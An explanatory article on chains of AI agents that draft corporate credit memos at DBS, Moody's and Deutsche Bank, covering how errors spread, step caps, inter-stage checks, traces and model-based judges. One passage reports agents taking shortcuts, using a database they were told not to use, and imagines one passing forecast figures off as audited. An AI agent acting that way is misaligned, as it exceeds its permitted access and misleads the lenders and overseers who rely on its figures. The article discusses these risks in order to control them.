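# Chains of AI agents that prepare credit memos: tracing failures, containing errors and limiting steps

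## How banks write credit memos and where agents come in

A bank uses a credit memo to decide whether to lend to a company. The banker who writes it describes the borrower's business, finances and risks, and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. The memo for a large company can draw on several years of accounts, industry research, the bank's lending rules and its history with the client. Some banks now give much of the reading and drafting to groups of language-model agents, each handling one part and passing on its result.

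### What a memo contains

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gives examiners guidance on judging the paperwork behind a loan in its handbook *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026). The OCC uses the term "loan approval package", which is broader than "credit memo". Examiners are told to look for a thorough analysis of how the borrower and any guarantor will repay, an account of earlier dealings with the client, the main risks and what offsets them, and proper support for the approval and the risk rating. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) covers the same subject in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). According to *Corporate Credit Risk Analysis*, an Open Risk Manual wiki entry that draws on those guidelines, banks lending to larger companies should assess the borrower's present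 and future ability to meet its obligations and compare the application with their own risk appetite, policies and limits.

Suppose a packaging manufacturer asks its bank for €20 million over five years to buy a second plant. The memo starts by describing the borrower (who owns it, what it makes, how long it has dealt with the bank) and the purpose of the loan. The purpose should fit the source of repayment. If the two are inconsistent, the OCC classes the underwriting as "liberal", the loosest of its three grades.

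The financial analysis comes next. One of its central figures is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. If the packaging company has €6 million a year available and owes €5 million in interest and principal, its ratio is 1.2. A borrower with a ratio below 1 cannot meet its payments out of income. The OCC gives the example of a loan on a medical office building whose ratio is 1.28 when the bank makes the loan and 1.15 three years later. In a stress test with lower rents, more empty space and higher interest rates, the ratio falls to 0.89. A memo that gave only the first figure would leave out both the decline and the shortfall under stress, which a lender needs to know about.

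A section on the industry puts the figures in context. SAMA, the Saudi central bank, lists an assessment of the borrower's industry among the factors banks may consider before granting credit. The memo then sets out the main risks, such as dependence on two large customers, and what mitigates them.

The internal rating comes next. It is the bank's own grade for the risk of the loan. The OCC's *Rating Credit Risk*, an older handbook, says banks should use ratings to determine or influence who may approve a loan, how much to lend and how to structure the loan, and to guide its price.

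A policy exception is a point on which a loan falls outside the bank's own rules. If the bank's policy requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.25, the packaging company's 1.2 is an exception. An exception does not necessarily rule out the loan. The OCC accepts that loans with approved and properly justified exceptions often carry acceptable risk. But someone has to notice the exception, document it with its justification and get approval at the right level. The OCC finds that when bank staff miss exceptions, the cause is often an error, a miscalculation, a breakdown in review or a system failure.

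The memo ends with the proposed terms and the recommendation. The terms cover the length of the loan, the repayment schedule, collateral, guarantees and covenants. Covenants are promises by the borrower, such as keeping debt below a stated multiple of earnings, and a good one lets the bank reopen the terms before the borrower's finances deteriorate badly. According to the summary in Open Risk Manual's *EBA Sustainable Lending Guidelines*, a credit decision in the EU should include all the conditions for the loan agreement and for paying out the money.

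### Who writes it, who approves it, and why it takes days

The relationship manager, the banker who looks after the client (the OCC usually says "loan officer"), prepares the credit memo, often with an analyst's help. Relationship managers know the client best and also have the most reason to want the loan approved. Some banks pay them partly for the volume they bring in, and the OCC warns that pay that overemphasises production can lead to unsupported risk-taking.

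The credit officer, who works in the risk function, challenges the memo and approves, changes or refuses the loan. The OCC does not require this arrangement, and it describes individual, joint and committee approval without recommending one over the others. It does observe that an independent approver whose main goal is credit quality can make the process more objective. Large or risky loans generally need a higher level of approval, and the board generally reviews any commercial loan whose default could damage the bank's finances. Committees pool knowledge, but they are slower and weaken personal accountability.

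People who were not there when the bank made the loan also read the memo. McCutchin, in *Credit Memorandum Best Practices and “The 5 C’s”*, calls it a road map for someone other than the loan officer. Outside examiners and the bank's own independent reviewers may return to the file. After a default, staff may compare the loan's terms with the underwriting guidelines to find out what went wrong. Even a well-written memo serves these readers badly if nobody can trace its figures.

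Most of the time goes into preparing the material before the writing starts. McKinsey's article on corporate credit, *The future is agentic*, describes credit officers who spend significant time gathering, examining and validating sources before they can write a narrative from them. At the bank in that example, credit officers draft the financial analysis themselves, so the division of labour varies between banks. When the credit officer has questions, the relationship manager goes back to the client or the spreadsheet, and if the loan amount changes, the ratios have to be recalculated. McKinsey says a traditional credit review takes days. Marcus Chromik, the chief risk officer of Deutsche Bank, told the firm about clients who used to wait weeks for a decision.

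### A chain of ten stages

Banks automated simpler lending long ago. The OCC notes that automated underwriting is most common for retail loans and that some banks use it for small businesses. Corporate lending was harder to automate because so much of the evidence is prose. Language models can process prose, and S&P Global's *Credit Memo Automation* (2025) presents the memo as well suited to them because it has a set structure, strict preparation rules and a large body of source material.

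The ten-stage example below shows how a builder might divide the packaging company's memo. Real systems differ in number and order.

| Stage | What it needs | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Client's name, loan request | Legal entity, registration number, sector |
| Extract its accounts | Legal entity | Figures as printed in the annual reports |
| Standardise them | Extracted figures | The same figures under the bank's own headings |
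| Compute ratios | Standardised accounts, loan request | Coverage, debt and profit ratios |
| Compare peers | Ratios, sector | The company's position among similar firms |
| Analyse the industry | Sector | Outlook for demand, costs and competition |
| Assign a rating | Ratios, peer comparison, industry analysis | Internal rating |
| Test against policy | Ratios, rating, loan request | List of policy exceptions |
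| Draft | All the analyses above | Text of each section |
| Assemble | Text, accounts, ratio tables, exceptions | The finished credit memo |

Each row is a stage, which is a group of steps that ends in one defined output. A step is one action by one agent, such as a call to a language model or to a tool. For instance, to extract one year's accounts, an agent might search a company register, download the annual report, locate the cash flow statement, copy the figures and check that the balance sheet balances. That makes five steps for one year and fifteen for three, so a chain of ten stages can easily contain more than fifty steps.

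An agent is a language model with its own instructions, and often tools, that carries out part of a task. One agent may handle a whole stage, or several may share it. A chain is a set of agents whose outputs feed one another, either in a single line or with branches. The orchestrator is the program or agent that determines which agent acts next and what it receives. The trace is the step-by-step record of a run. A useful trace includes each step's inputs as well as its outputs, because a wrong ratio looks the same whether the agent miscalculated or received a wrong figure.

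Nine of the ten stages in the table run in sequence, each waiting for the one before. The exception is the industry analysis, which needs only the sector, so it can start once the chain has identified the company and run alongside the work on the accounts. Splitting up the work within stages saves more time. Three agents can extract three years of accounts at once, and others can collect the peers' figures before the borrower's ratios are ready. The policy test can also begin early for rules that depend only on ratios, but limits tied to the rating have to wait for it.

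Some stages don't need a language model. S&P Global advises banks to fill financial tables and projections from templates connected to data sources, because a language model would add complexity and might invent figures. In the packaging example, ordinary code should divide 6 by 5. S&P Global considers agents excellent at summarising and at linking a financial trend to an explanation already in the sources, but not yet fully reliable at producing their own explanations. If that is right, people need to read the industry analysis and the draft more closely than the fluent writing might suggest.

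### Why builders split the work

A single model with a long list of instructions could in principle write the whole memo. One reason to divide the task is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, known as its context limit. These limits have grown, and one borrower's annual report may fit comfortably, but a memo may also require several years of reports, the peers' accounts, industry research and the credit policy. Even when everything fits, irrelevant text gives an agent more chances to pick up the wrong number. An agent that standardises accounts, for example, doesn't need a forecast of packaging demand.

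Another reason to use separate agents is that the builder can give each one only the tools and data its job requires. For example, the agent that identifies the company needs a company register, and the rating stage needs the bank's rating model. The builder can also replace one agent without rebuilding the rest, and can run agents at the same time, within the limits just described.

McKinsey sketches a design with three layers of agents. The first takes in annual reports and other data, calculates metrics and drafts text. The second monitors each step for complete data, consistent logic and compliance with policy, and the third compiles the findings into a coherent draft. A credit officer then validates and finalises the draft. For the most complex and highest-risk lending, McKinsey expects the process to remain mostly manual, with agents only doing repetitive work and supplying information.

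The claimed time savings are large. McKinsey reports that one financial institution halved the time it needs for financial-risk analyses, and S&P Global sees the potential to save up to half of an analyst's time on a complex memo, based on proofs of concept in its own labs. Both firms sell services in this field, and neither gives an error rate with its figure. Any time analysts spend checking numbers reduces the time they save on drafting. S&P Global also cautions that preparing the content and building the agents can take several months and millions of dollars, and that keeping the system current requires further spending.

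### Fixed workflows and self-directed agents

Builders also have to decide who or what sets the order of work. In a fixed workflow, they write the order into the program beforehand. The orchestrator is then ordinary software that starts the ratio stage when the standardised accounts arrive, for every borrower and in every run. Language models do the work inside the stages but don't affect their order.

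In a self-directed system, a language model chooses the next step based on what the chain has found so far. Suppose a footnote in the packaging company's accounts discloses that the company sold a division midway through the year. Last year's cash flow then overstates what the remaining business can earn. A fixed workflow would keep using the old figure unless its builder had planned for this. A self-directed agent could search for restated accounts, send them back through standardisation and have the ratios recomputed.

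Because of that flexibility, nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will take, and two runs on the same borrower may follow different routes. An agent may also keep searching for a document that does not exist. A missing stage is obvious in a fixed workflow, but in a self-directed one a reviewer must work out whether the agent had a good reason to skip the peer comparison. Many builders fix the order of stages and allow the agent some freedom within each. This approach suits credit memos because bank policy already dictates much of what a memo must cover, and McKinsey expects most agent workflows to replicate existing practices and policies.

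Either design leaves the bank with two problems. The first is that errors spread. An agent that receives a wrong cash flow figure will normally treat it as correct, so the error can pass into the ratios, the rating, the policy test and the text. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an error can affect before something stops it. The second is failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step responsible for a wrong result. This is difficult because the credit officer sees a finished memo, and the mistake behind a doubtful recommendation may lie dozens of steps back.

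Designers respond mainly with step caps and checks between stages. A step cap limits how many steps a chain may take before it must stop or hand over to a person. DBS, a Singapore bank, applies one in a system of 70 to 80 agents. A check between stages tests one stage's output before the next stage may use it, for example by comparing the extracted cash flow with the printed accounts. A cap keeps a run short enough to follow but doesn't test the figures, so a wrong number copied in the second step would get through under almost any cap. A check can stop that number, if it catches enough real errors without holding up too many correct figures.

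## DBS: a cap on steps in a system of 70 to 80 agents

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, uses a step cap and checks between stages in the system that drafts its corporate credit memos. Most of what is publicly known about these controls comes from a July 2026 interview that Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, gave for Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. He described what the system does in some detail but outlined its controls only briefly.

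### From annual report to decision

A relationship manager at DBS used to spend days preparing a memo. In Panchmatia's account, the reading could include a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the client's financial statements and an analysis of its industry. The agents now gather this material, along with outside news, the bank's internal notes on the client and information about competitors, and deliver the result in a set format. The system covers large and mid-sized corporate clients, according to *DBS rolls out agentic AI for corporate credit assessments* (Rojan, 2026).

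Before the draft is ready for approval, the relationship manager uses a chat window to ask the system to justify its conclusions and produce supporting evidence. If the draft called the packaging manufacturer's two largest customers secure, the manager could ask why. DBS has not explained where the answer would come from. A link to the page that an agent used when it wrote the sentence would help trace a mistake, but a justification that the model composes afterwards may sound just as convincing without showing how the claim got into the memo.

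Panchmatia says the agents sometimes find things that a banker might miss, such as what a client's competitors are doing in other markets. Some clients responded warmly when their relationship manager raised these ideas. This helps sales, but it isn't evidence that the credit analysis is accurate.

A credit manager reviews the draft and makes the final lending decision, according to The Business Times, which interviewed DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, in May 2026. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit, Ant scales FX forecasting* also notes that DBS does not describe the agents as making the credit decision.

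The bank's credit risk managers can also use the agents to do more research and refine the memo. This could weaken the separation between the person who prepares a memo and the person who challenges it. If the agents miss the footnote about the packaging company's sold division, a credit officer who questions the same agents may get answers that also omit it, and would have to open the annual report to find the footnote.

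### Targets and results

On 19 August 2026 DBS announced that it was extending the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers around the world, after a pilot with 150 staff. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the bank estimates that credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time. It aims to cut that time by at least 30%.

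For a manager at the top of that range, a 30% cut would free 12% of total working time, or 4.8 hours in a 40-hour week, and managers who spend less of their time on memos would gain less. The target is smaller than the 50% cut that McKinsey reports for financial-risk analyses at another institution.

DBS has a target but does not appear to have published a measured time saving for memos, either from the pilot or since the rollout. In May The Business Times described a major improvement in memo writing but gave no figure. On 6 August Tan told reporters that the bank had picked 12 large processes for its enterprise agents, which support complex workflows, according to a briefing transcript published by DBS (2026). The bank had only just started on them and had yet to measure their effect. Speaking about AI across the whole bank on 5 November, she said she was "optimistic" that its investment,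 including in agents, was coming to fruition, according to The Business Times' *DBS eyes prime brokerage business as Q3 profit falls 5%* (2026).

DBS says data analytics and AI produced about S$1 billion of economic value in 2025, from more than 2,000 models. But Tan said in August that this figure covered what she called deterministic or classic AI, so it can't serve as evidence of the memo agents' value. She said the value of newer systems is harder to isolate, partly because staff may use the time they save to bring in business, so the same benefit could be counted twice.

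DBS has a method that could produce such evidence, which Panchmatia described to Chaban (2026) in *The trust*, an interview on the website of Google Cloud, whose technology the bank uses. DBS gives one group of staff an AI tool, has another group work without it, and counts the difference between them as the tool's value. For its customer service assistant, the bank reports calls up to 20% shorter and accuracy above 95% in key tasks. The same comparison for memos would need to include the hours managers spend questioning and correcting drafts. It would also need to count the mistakes that reach the credit officer, because a faster memo with more errors could cost the bank more than it saves.

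### Why DBS limits the steps

Panchmatia begins his case for limits with agents that handle dozens of tasks in sequence. He says failures become harder to trace as these grow: "Your problem – unexplainability, the blast zone – becomes bigger and bigger." By "blast zone" he means the blast radius.

Failures become harder to trace and errors harder to contain as the number of steps grows. If a coverage ratio is wrong at the end of a chain of six sequential steps, an investigator has six steps to examine, compared with 60 in a chain of 60. A wrong cash flow figure at the second step can affect four later steps in the shorter chain and 58 in the longer one.

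Computer Weekly reports that DBS responds by capping the number of steps that any single chain performs and applying checks between stages. The magazine paraphrases this in one sentence, and the interview doesn't quote Panchmatia directly on either control. His reasoning is clear enough, but the public description of the design gives very little detail.

### How a cap can fit 80 agents

Figures for the system's size vary. Panchmatia cited roughly 70 to 80 agents, The Business Times as many as 70, and the August announcement more than 70 tasks. The system may have grown between May and July, or the sources may have rounded differently. Tasks and agents are also different units, and none of these figures is a count of steps.

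The number of agents still makes the cap puzzling. Computer Weekly calls the whole system a chain of 70 to 80 agents. If each agent acts at least once, a complete run takes at least 70 steps, and probably several times that. A cap on the whole run would have to be even higher, so it would do little to keep the run short enough to follow.

DBS most likely divides the work into short segments, caps the steps in each one and checks its output before the next segment starts. This is an inference from the two controls and the number of agents. *The 80 agent chain behind one loan*, from the newsletter ai4fis, states as fact that DBS uses so many agents because smaller jobs are easier to control, but Panchmatia does not give that reason in the interview.

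Suppose, for example, that 75 agents work in 15 segments of five, and each agent normally takes three steps. Each segment then takes 15 steps, and the whole memo takes 225. A cap of 20 steps per segment would stop an agent stuck in an endless search without interrupting normal runs. The whole memo could still take well over 20 steps.

Tracing would also be easier if the checks were reliable. If the bank's records showed that the standardised accounts were correct when they passed their check, an investigator tracing a wrong ratio could ignore every step before that point. But if the check had let a wrong figure through, the next segment would use that figure and start a new step count. The error could then pass through all the remaining segments without any of them reaching its cap. In a segmented system, how far an error spreads depends more on the quality of the checks than on the size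 of the cap.

DBS might instead apply the cap to the longest path through the system and run many agents in parallel. With eight branches of ten agents each, 80 agents could contribute to a memo under a cap of ten steps. The bank might also use "step" to mean a whole task, such as extracting a set of accounts, in which case ten steps could include hundreds of calls to language models.

DBS has not said publicly which of these it does, how large the cap is or what happens when a chain reaches it. It is also unclear whether a relationship manager's question in the chat window starts a new count. DBS has not explained what its checks involve either. They might compare figures with the source documents, recalculate ratios, use a second model to assess the output or send it to a person. These methods would catch different mistakes, and DBS has not published a catch rate or a false alarm rate.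 Another bank could adopt the general idea from the interview, but it would have to work out the design itself.

### Shortcuts and halts

Panchmatia is more worried about how agents behave than about the length of the chain. He says the technology looks for the easiest path, which "may not be the right path". In his example, an agent has permission to query two databases but has instructions to use only one for a particular task. It later finds that it can answer faster by using both. He says such cases have occurred elsewhere in the industry and not at DBS, but the interview names none.

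In credit work, a shortcut of this kind could do harm even when the answer looked reasonable. An agent might be told to take the packaging company's cash flow only from audited accounts, but also have access to management's forecasts in the bank's notes. If it combined the two, the memo would present a partly forecast figure as an audited one. A step cap probably wouldn't catch this, because a quicker route tends to use fewer steps. A check on the figure might also miss it if the forecast was close to the audited result. The bank would need to record each query and compare it with the agent's instructions. Better still, it could remove the agent's access to the notes for that task, which is easier when each agent has a narrow job.

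Under Panchmatia's rule, the bank must flag every deviation from expected behaviour and halt the process for review. (Computer Weekly prints "unexpected behaviour", apparently by mistake.) DBS therefore has to define expected behaviour in advance, which is fairly simple in a fixed workflow but much harder when an agent chooses its own route. The rule fits his advice that builders should for now make agents more deterministic, or predictable, though not completely so.

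Halting at every deviation could interrupt many memos in a system of this size. If each of 75 agents deviated independently in 1% of runs, about 53% of memos would stop at least once. Many of those deviations might be harmless, such as when an agent used a second database because the first was offline. These rates are illustrative, since DBS has not reported how often its system halts or what reviewers find when it does.

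### The control plane and the limits on autonomy

Rules like this depend on the bank knowing which agent did what. DBS supervises its agents through a shared software layer it calls a "control plane". This layer covers identity, monitoring, traceability, security and evaluation, enforces policy, and includes kill switches that stop an agent. Tan told The Business Times that the bank keeps a registry with a number and identification details for every agent. *Agentic AI is here* (Panchmatia, 2025) also mentions audit trails, defined routes for escalating problems to people, and fallback mechanisms. *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, in The Business Times, reports that Singapore's financial regulator published a white paper with similar aims in July 2026, proposing checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before it goes ahead.

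Providers usually charge for language models by the token, a small unit of text, so DBS limits its token use by keeping memory in the surrounding application and passing the model only additional context. If a memo leaves out an important fact, the model may have received it but not used it, or the application may never have passed it on. The trace can show which happened only if it records both what the application held and what the model received.

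DBS also keeps the agents that staff build for themselves away from its production systems. Employees created 10,000 of these personal agents within months of gaining the ability in late 2025. The bank builds its enterprise agents, which do use production systems, in-house and under the same controls as its other software.

The Asian Banker's *DBS sustains record first-quarter income on customer flows as rate compression bites* (2026) reported that DBS already used AI in preparing credit memos when it had only begun to develop the control plane that supervises this work. This fits Panchmatia's complaint that controls lag behind capability. "For argument's sake", he put the speed of innovation at 5x in capability and 1x in governance, which are illustrative numbers with no measurement behind them. He says banks should close the gap before they allow agents to act autonomously.

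The bank still expects AI to become more autonomous. In its 2025 annual report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* (2026), Tan foresees AI moving from "copilot" to "autopilot". The two positions are compatible if they differ only on timing, but DBS has not said how it will decide when AI is ready for more autonomy. For now, it lets AI work without human review where mistakes would do less harm. Its corporate banking chatbot answers customers' questions about forms and fees without an employee checking the replies, but it does not give advice or carry out transactions.

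## Moody's and Deutsche Bank: other ways to build a memo system

Moody's, the credit rating and data company, sells banks a workflow that drafts credit memos. It has published much more about how this product works than DBS has about its own system. Deutsche Bank also uses agents in credit analysis and has described them mostly in interviews, one of which appears in the McKinsey article that sets out a layered design.

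### How Moody's divides the memo

Cristina Pieretti, who heads digital content and innovation at Moody's, described the division of labour to VentureBeat, a technology news site, when the company launched the product. One agent identifies the company and checks that it has the right legal entity. Another extracts financial data from the 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies file with their regulator, and avoids third-party copies. Other agents handle peer companies and risk. The agents can work in parallel, and the workflow joins their results at the end.

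Parallel branches contain some errors. If the peer agent picks an unsuitable competitor for the packaging manufacturer, the mistake stays in the peer analysis until the system combines the results. An error by the agent that identifies the company spreads much further. If it confuses the manufacturer with a sister company of a similar name, every later agent will analyse the wrong business. Their sections will agree with one another, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

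In *Connected intelligence*, a 2026 Moody's white paper, O'Brien and Pieretti describe a system in which an agent can save intermediate findings to an external memory. Otherwise, those findings could be lost when the model's context fills up on a long job. The workflow can retrieve them for the final synthesis. Separate sub-agents cover financial analysis, the sector, environmental and social disclosures, and peers, and each sees only the material for its own task.

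The system summarises each agent's output before passing it to the next agent. O'Brien and Pieretti claim that 300 well-chosen tokens routinely give better results than 100,000 unfocused ones containing the same evidence, though they cite no experiment. Summaries can also leave out important caveats. For example, the financial agent might read the footnote about the packaging company's sold division but include only the €6 million cash flow in its summary. The drafting agent would then receive a figure that matches the accounts, with nothing to indicate the caveat.

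As a further control, the search system filters documents by company, jurisdiction, type and date before a model reads them, because an agent can copy an outdated report accurately and still be wrong. In O'Brien and Pieretti's example, a refinancing announced in the morning invalidates last week's debt ratios.

Each run produces a trace that records, for every step, the sources and data points the agent retrieved and the content it used. The trace can also include the model version, the scores that ranked the search results and the evaluation scores for the output. An investigator could use this record to tell whether a wrong cash flow figure came from the wrong year's report or from a misreading of the right one. To explain the missing footnote, the investigator would need both the financial agent's full findings and the summary it passed on. Any changes an analyst later makes to the draft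 would need a separate record.

### A test before release

Moody's uses models from several providers and adopts stronger ones as they appear, according to its blog post *How we're turning promise into performance*. Each change could break part of its system, since a new model might extract tables better but summarise footnotes worse. Moody's says in the same post that it measures every update against its benchmarks.

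The release test is meant to find this out before customers do. When engineers change a prompt, a retrieval method or a model, the changed system answers a set of test questions. A separate language model, the judge, splits each answer into claims and compares them with the retrieved sources. In O'Brien and Pieretti's diagram, a change that scores above 90% goes into production, and any other change goes back for revision.

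The decision depends on several scores. Groundedness, which O'Brien and Pieretti also call faithfulness, measures whether the sources support each claim. Completeness measures whether the answer covers every part of the question, and pertinence measures whether the answer is useful in context. The blog post adds "super-groundedness" for claims that the source states literally. If the packaging company's accounts show a cash flow of €6 million, that figure is super-grounded. The coverage ratio of 1.2 is only grounded, because someone has to calculate it, so a reviewer should check the calculation as well as the source.

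O'Brien and Pieretti don't explain how they combine these scores into one number. If 90% meant that the sources supported nine claims in ten, a version that barely passed could put 20 unsupported claims into a memo with 200 claims. A wrong coverage ratio would do far more harm than a loose adjective in the industry section, but a simple percentage counts them equally.

A release test also differs from a check between stages because it measures how a version of the software performs on benchmark cases, before that version has processed the packaging company's accounts. The version could score 97% and misread those accounts the next day, and there would be no new test because the software had not changed. A check between stages examines this borrower's figures and can stop them from going further. The release test is better at finding systematic faults, such as a new model that drops minus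 signs, before they affect hundreds of memos.

Benchmarks also go out of date. According to a study that O'Brien and Pieretti cite but don't name, 67% of systems that answer from retrieved documents lose significant retrieval accuracy within 90 days of deployment. Such a decline is plausible because new filings and new kinds of question arrive while the test set stays the same. Moody's says it recalibrates its benchmarks continuously.

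### A model judging a model

O'Brien and Pieretti admit to "a degree of circularity" in using one language model to evaluate another, and say the practice has its own failure modes. For example, companies often print losses in brackets. If both the extraction agent and the judge read a bracketed loss as a profit, the judge will find that the source supports the claim.

Moody's remedy is to add human review and evaluator models tuned for accuracy in finance. Tuning should reduce the number of mistakes that the two models share, but only the human reviewers fully avoid the problem of one model checking another. How much they help depends on how many answers they read and how often they overrule the evaluator, and Moody's has published neither figure. For arithmetic, ordinary code avoids the problem more easily.

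### What happens on a live memo

Moody's is less specific about checks during a run. O'Brien and Pieretti call the separation of agents a containment mechanism, because each agent's reasoning "can be inspected and validated" before its output enters the next stage. They don't say who or what would do this, what standard the output has to meet, or what happens if the output falls short. The trace may include a low evaluation score for a memo, but they describe nothing that would stop that memo from reaching the customer.

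Moody's describes the memos on its product page as "ready for expert review and refinement", which leaves the last check to the bank's own staff. Its related scorecard agent for private credit comes closer to checking figures during the process, because Moody's (2026) says customers' staff can validate critical financial data points.

A threshold can also determine how an agent handles a live case. In an example from Moody's *Software, AI Agents and Agentic*, an agent escalates a case to a credit officer or starts a deeper investigation if the borrower's probability of default exceeds a set level. If the probability is low, the agent may go on to draft the memo. This directs attention to risky borrowers but doesn't test whether the analysis is right. An inflated cash flow figure makes a borrower look safer, so a case with that error would be less likely to reach a credit officer early.

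### Monitoring agents in McKinsey's design

McKinsey puts more of the checking inside the run. The second of its three layers of agents monitors each step and might include a critic agent, which gives feedback on data quality and outputs, and a control agent, which checks the other agents' actions against the bank's standards and makes sure the system documents those actions.

For the packaging company, the monitors could report that one of the three years of accounts is missing, that the text calls debt coverage comfortable although the ratio has fallen, and that the memo doesn't list the 1.2 ratio as an exception to the bank's minimum of 1.25. These tests of completeness, consistency and policy would be useful, but none would show that an agent had miscopied €5 million from the accounts as €6 million. To find that error, the critic agent would have to check the figure against the accounts,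 and McKinsey doesn't specify whether it does.

It is also unclear whether a monitor can stop the chain. McKinsey describes a system at an unnamed financial institution that flags for the credit officer where information is missing or where a draft doesn't yet follow policy guidelines. These flags help the officer, but other agents may already have used the faulty figure by the time the officer sees them.

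The third layer, which assembles the draft, can also introduce errors. An agent that turns separate findings into smooth prose can drop a qualification or hide a contradiction between two sections. If the monitors finish before assembly begins, only the credit officer can catch these errors.

McKinsey also advises banks to start before their data is perfect, and says the first version of a system can help correct for poor data. Such corrections can conflict with monitoring for completeness. If an agent fills in the missing year with an estimate, the monitor will detect three years of figures and raise no alarm, unless the system marks which figures are estimates.

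### Deutsche Bank's account

Marcus Chromik, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, told McKinsey that the bank first thought of using agents for financial analysis and for assessing the risks in a client's business model. He believes they can support almost any part of a credit review that requires drafting. He said the bank builds controls into the drafting itself and so gets "early signs of any issues".

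Checks during a run are attractive mainly because of the timing Chromik describes. A problem found while an agent is drafting the financial analysis has had less chance to reach the rating and the recommendation. Chromik didn't say what the controls test, whether they can halt the drafting, or how many of the early signs are real problems. He said it was "early days" and advised other banks to keep people involved and to let staff see the technology's flaws as well as its opportunities.

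Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in January that the bank had recently started using its first agentic AI system, but he did not name the task. He also listed automated credit processes among the measures for a leaner organisation, in a speech published in Sewing and von Moltke's *Annual Media Conference* (2026). In October the technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, described an internal platform called ADA on which the bank develops, monitors and controls its agents, according to Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. ADA also lets the bank switch between AI models. Moody's would put such a switch through its release test, but Deutsche Bank has not described a test of its own.

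Deverdun also talked about speed, but the two versions of her interview differ. In the English one, a project that went live in the summer is helping to cut decisions for some smaller companies from weeks to minutes, and some decisions for multinationals from months to weeks. In the German one, *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"* by Sims and Ersen (2026), the project has started and the shorter time for multinationals is one of her goals. Until the bank publishes results, it is safer to treat the figures as showing the intended direction of change, not its measured size. They also describe lending decisions, which involve more than the memo. A decision within minutes would leave a credit officer little time to read a memo, and neither version explains who approves these loans.

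### Where the checks sit

| | Before release | During the run | On the finished draft | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Release test with a pass mark | Filters on documents; validation of each agent's output is possible | The customer's reviewers | Sources, data and content used at each step; optional scores and model version |
| McKinsey's design | Team sets measures of quality | Agents monitor completeness, consistency and policy | Credit officer | Control agent ensures that actions are documented |
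| Deutsche Bank | Not published | Controls inside drafting, details not published | Credit officers use the drafts; review procedure not published | ADA monitors agents' activity; contents of the record not published |

None of the three mentions a cap on steps like the one at DBS. Moody's describes its release test and its trace in most detail, while McKinsey concentrates on what happens during a run. The two approaches would work well together, because a tested version can still make a mistake on a particular borrower, and monitoring agents can get worse when someone changes the model behind them. A bank that buys the Moody's workflow should ask which validations run on every memo and whether a failed one stops the chain. If Moody's can say only that validation is possible, the bank needs to build its own check on the figures.

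### The time savings, and the missing measure of quality

The most striking claim is that a memo that used to take 40 hours now takes two minutes. Pieretti gave the two-minute figure to VentureBeat, which put the traditional time at 40 hours "or more". Chambers's *From Research Assistant to agentic revolution*, an article for a magazine published with Microsoft's support, puts it at "up to" 40 hours. Forty hours is therefore a minimum in one article and a maximum in the other, and neither describes a study behind the figure.

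The comparison is also uneven, because the 40 hours cover preparing a memo, while the two minutes cover only the software's production of a draft, which someone still has to read, question and correct. Pavle Sabic, also of Moody's, gave a more cautious estimate to Emerj, a research and media company that covers AI in business. He said the time fell by around 60% with people supervising the output, and that agents able to produce memos independently were not yet in widespread use. A 40-hour memo would still take about 16 hours at that rate.

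In a case study of an unnamed European bank with about 14 million customers, Moody's reports that first drafts took under 15 minutes instead of the usual two weeks. The bank had been outsourcing its memos, so the two weeks probably included time waiting for the supplier. The trial also showed that the templates were too inflexible for the bank's varied portfolio. Moody's then built a highly customised template for one priority segment, with others to follow by sector. Drafting may be as fast in those sectors, but the 15-minute figure doesn't include the work of building each new template.

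McKinsey's productivity figures are also ambiguous. From its own experience with clients, it reports a "productivity uplift" for each use of agents of 40% at first and up to 80% once the complete system is in place. If productivity means output per hour, those gains would cut the time for a task by 29% and 44%. But the institution that halved its time on financial-risk analyses would then have gained 100%, which is outside the range, so McKinsey may simply mean time saved. McKinsey does not name that institution, so the 50% saving can't be attributed to Deutsche Bank, even though Chromik's interview appears in the same article and concerns similar work.

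Moody's earns money from the software and McKinsey from advising on it, so outside evidence would be useful. Experience has also been limited. McKinsey's earlier article, *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, reports a survey in which only 12% of North American respondents had deployed any generative AI use case in credit, and memo drafting was mostly at the pilot stage.

No independent measure of memo quality appears to exist for any of these systems. A fair test would give experienced credit officers memos on the same borrowers, some written by agents and some by analysts, without telling them which were which. The officers would count wrong figures, missed policy exceptions and omitted risks, and record how long each memo took to correct. The European bank was in a good position to try this because it already had outsourced memos to compare with the new drafts. Its evaluation aimed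 partly to see whether the agents could match or exceed the quality of the existing process. The case study calls the drafts "high-quality" but gives no error count for them or for the existing process.

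## How one wrong figure spreads through a memo

An agent can copy a figure accurately from an annual report and still put the wrong figure into a credit memo. The example below starts with this kind of error. The company and all the numbers are invented.

### Earnings of 125 million instead of 100 million

A chemicals distributor has debt of €400 million, including the loan it has asked for, and pays €30 million a year in interest. Its annual report gives reported earnings of €100 million and adjusted earnings of €125 million, where earnings means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The adjusted figure adds back €25 million of restructuring and legal costs that management regards as one-off. The bank's policy is to use reported earnings and to limit debt to 3.5 times that figure. The agent that extracts figures from the accounts takes adjusted earnings instead.

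The next stage files the €125 million under the bank's own heading, "earnings", and drops the word "adjusted". Later agents cannot tell from their input which figure they have received. The ratio stage does its arithmetic correctly, but debt to earnings comes out at 3.2 instead of 4.0. Interest cover, which is earnings divided by interest, comes out at 4.2 instead of 3.3.

Suppose four similar companies have debt ratios of 2.9, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, all based on reported earnings. The distributor should rank as the most indebted of the five, but the peer comparison ranks it as the second least. The rating model then produces a 5 instead of a 6, on a scale where 1 is safest. The better grade could also send the memo to a less senior credit officer.

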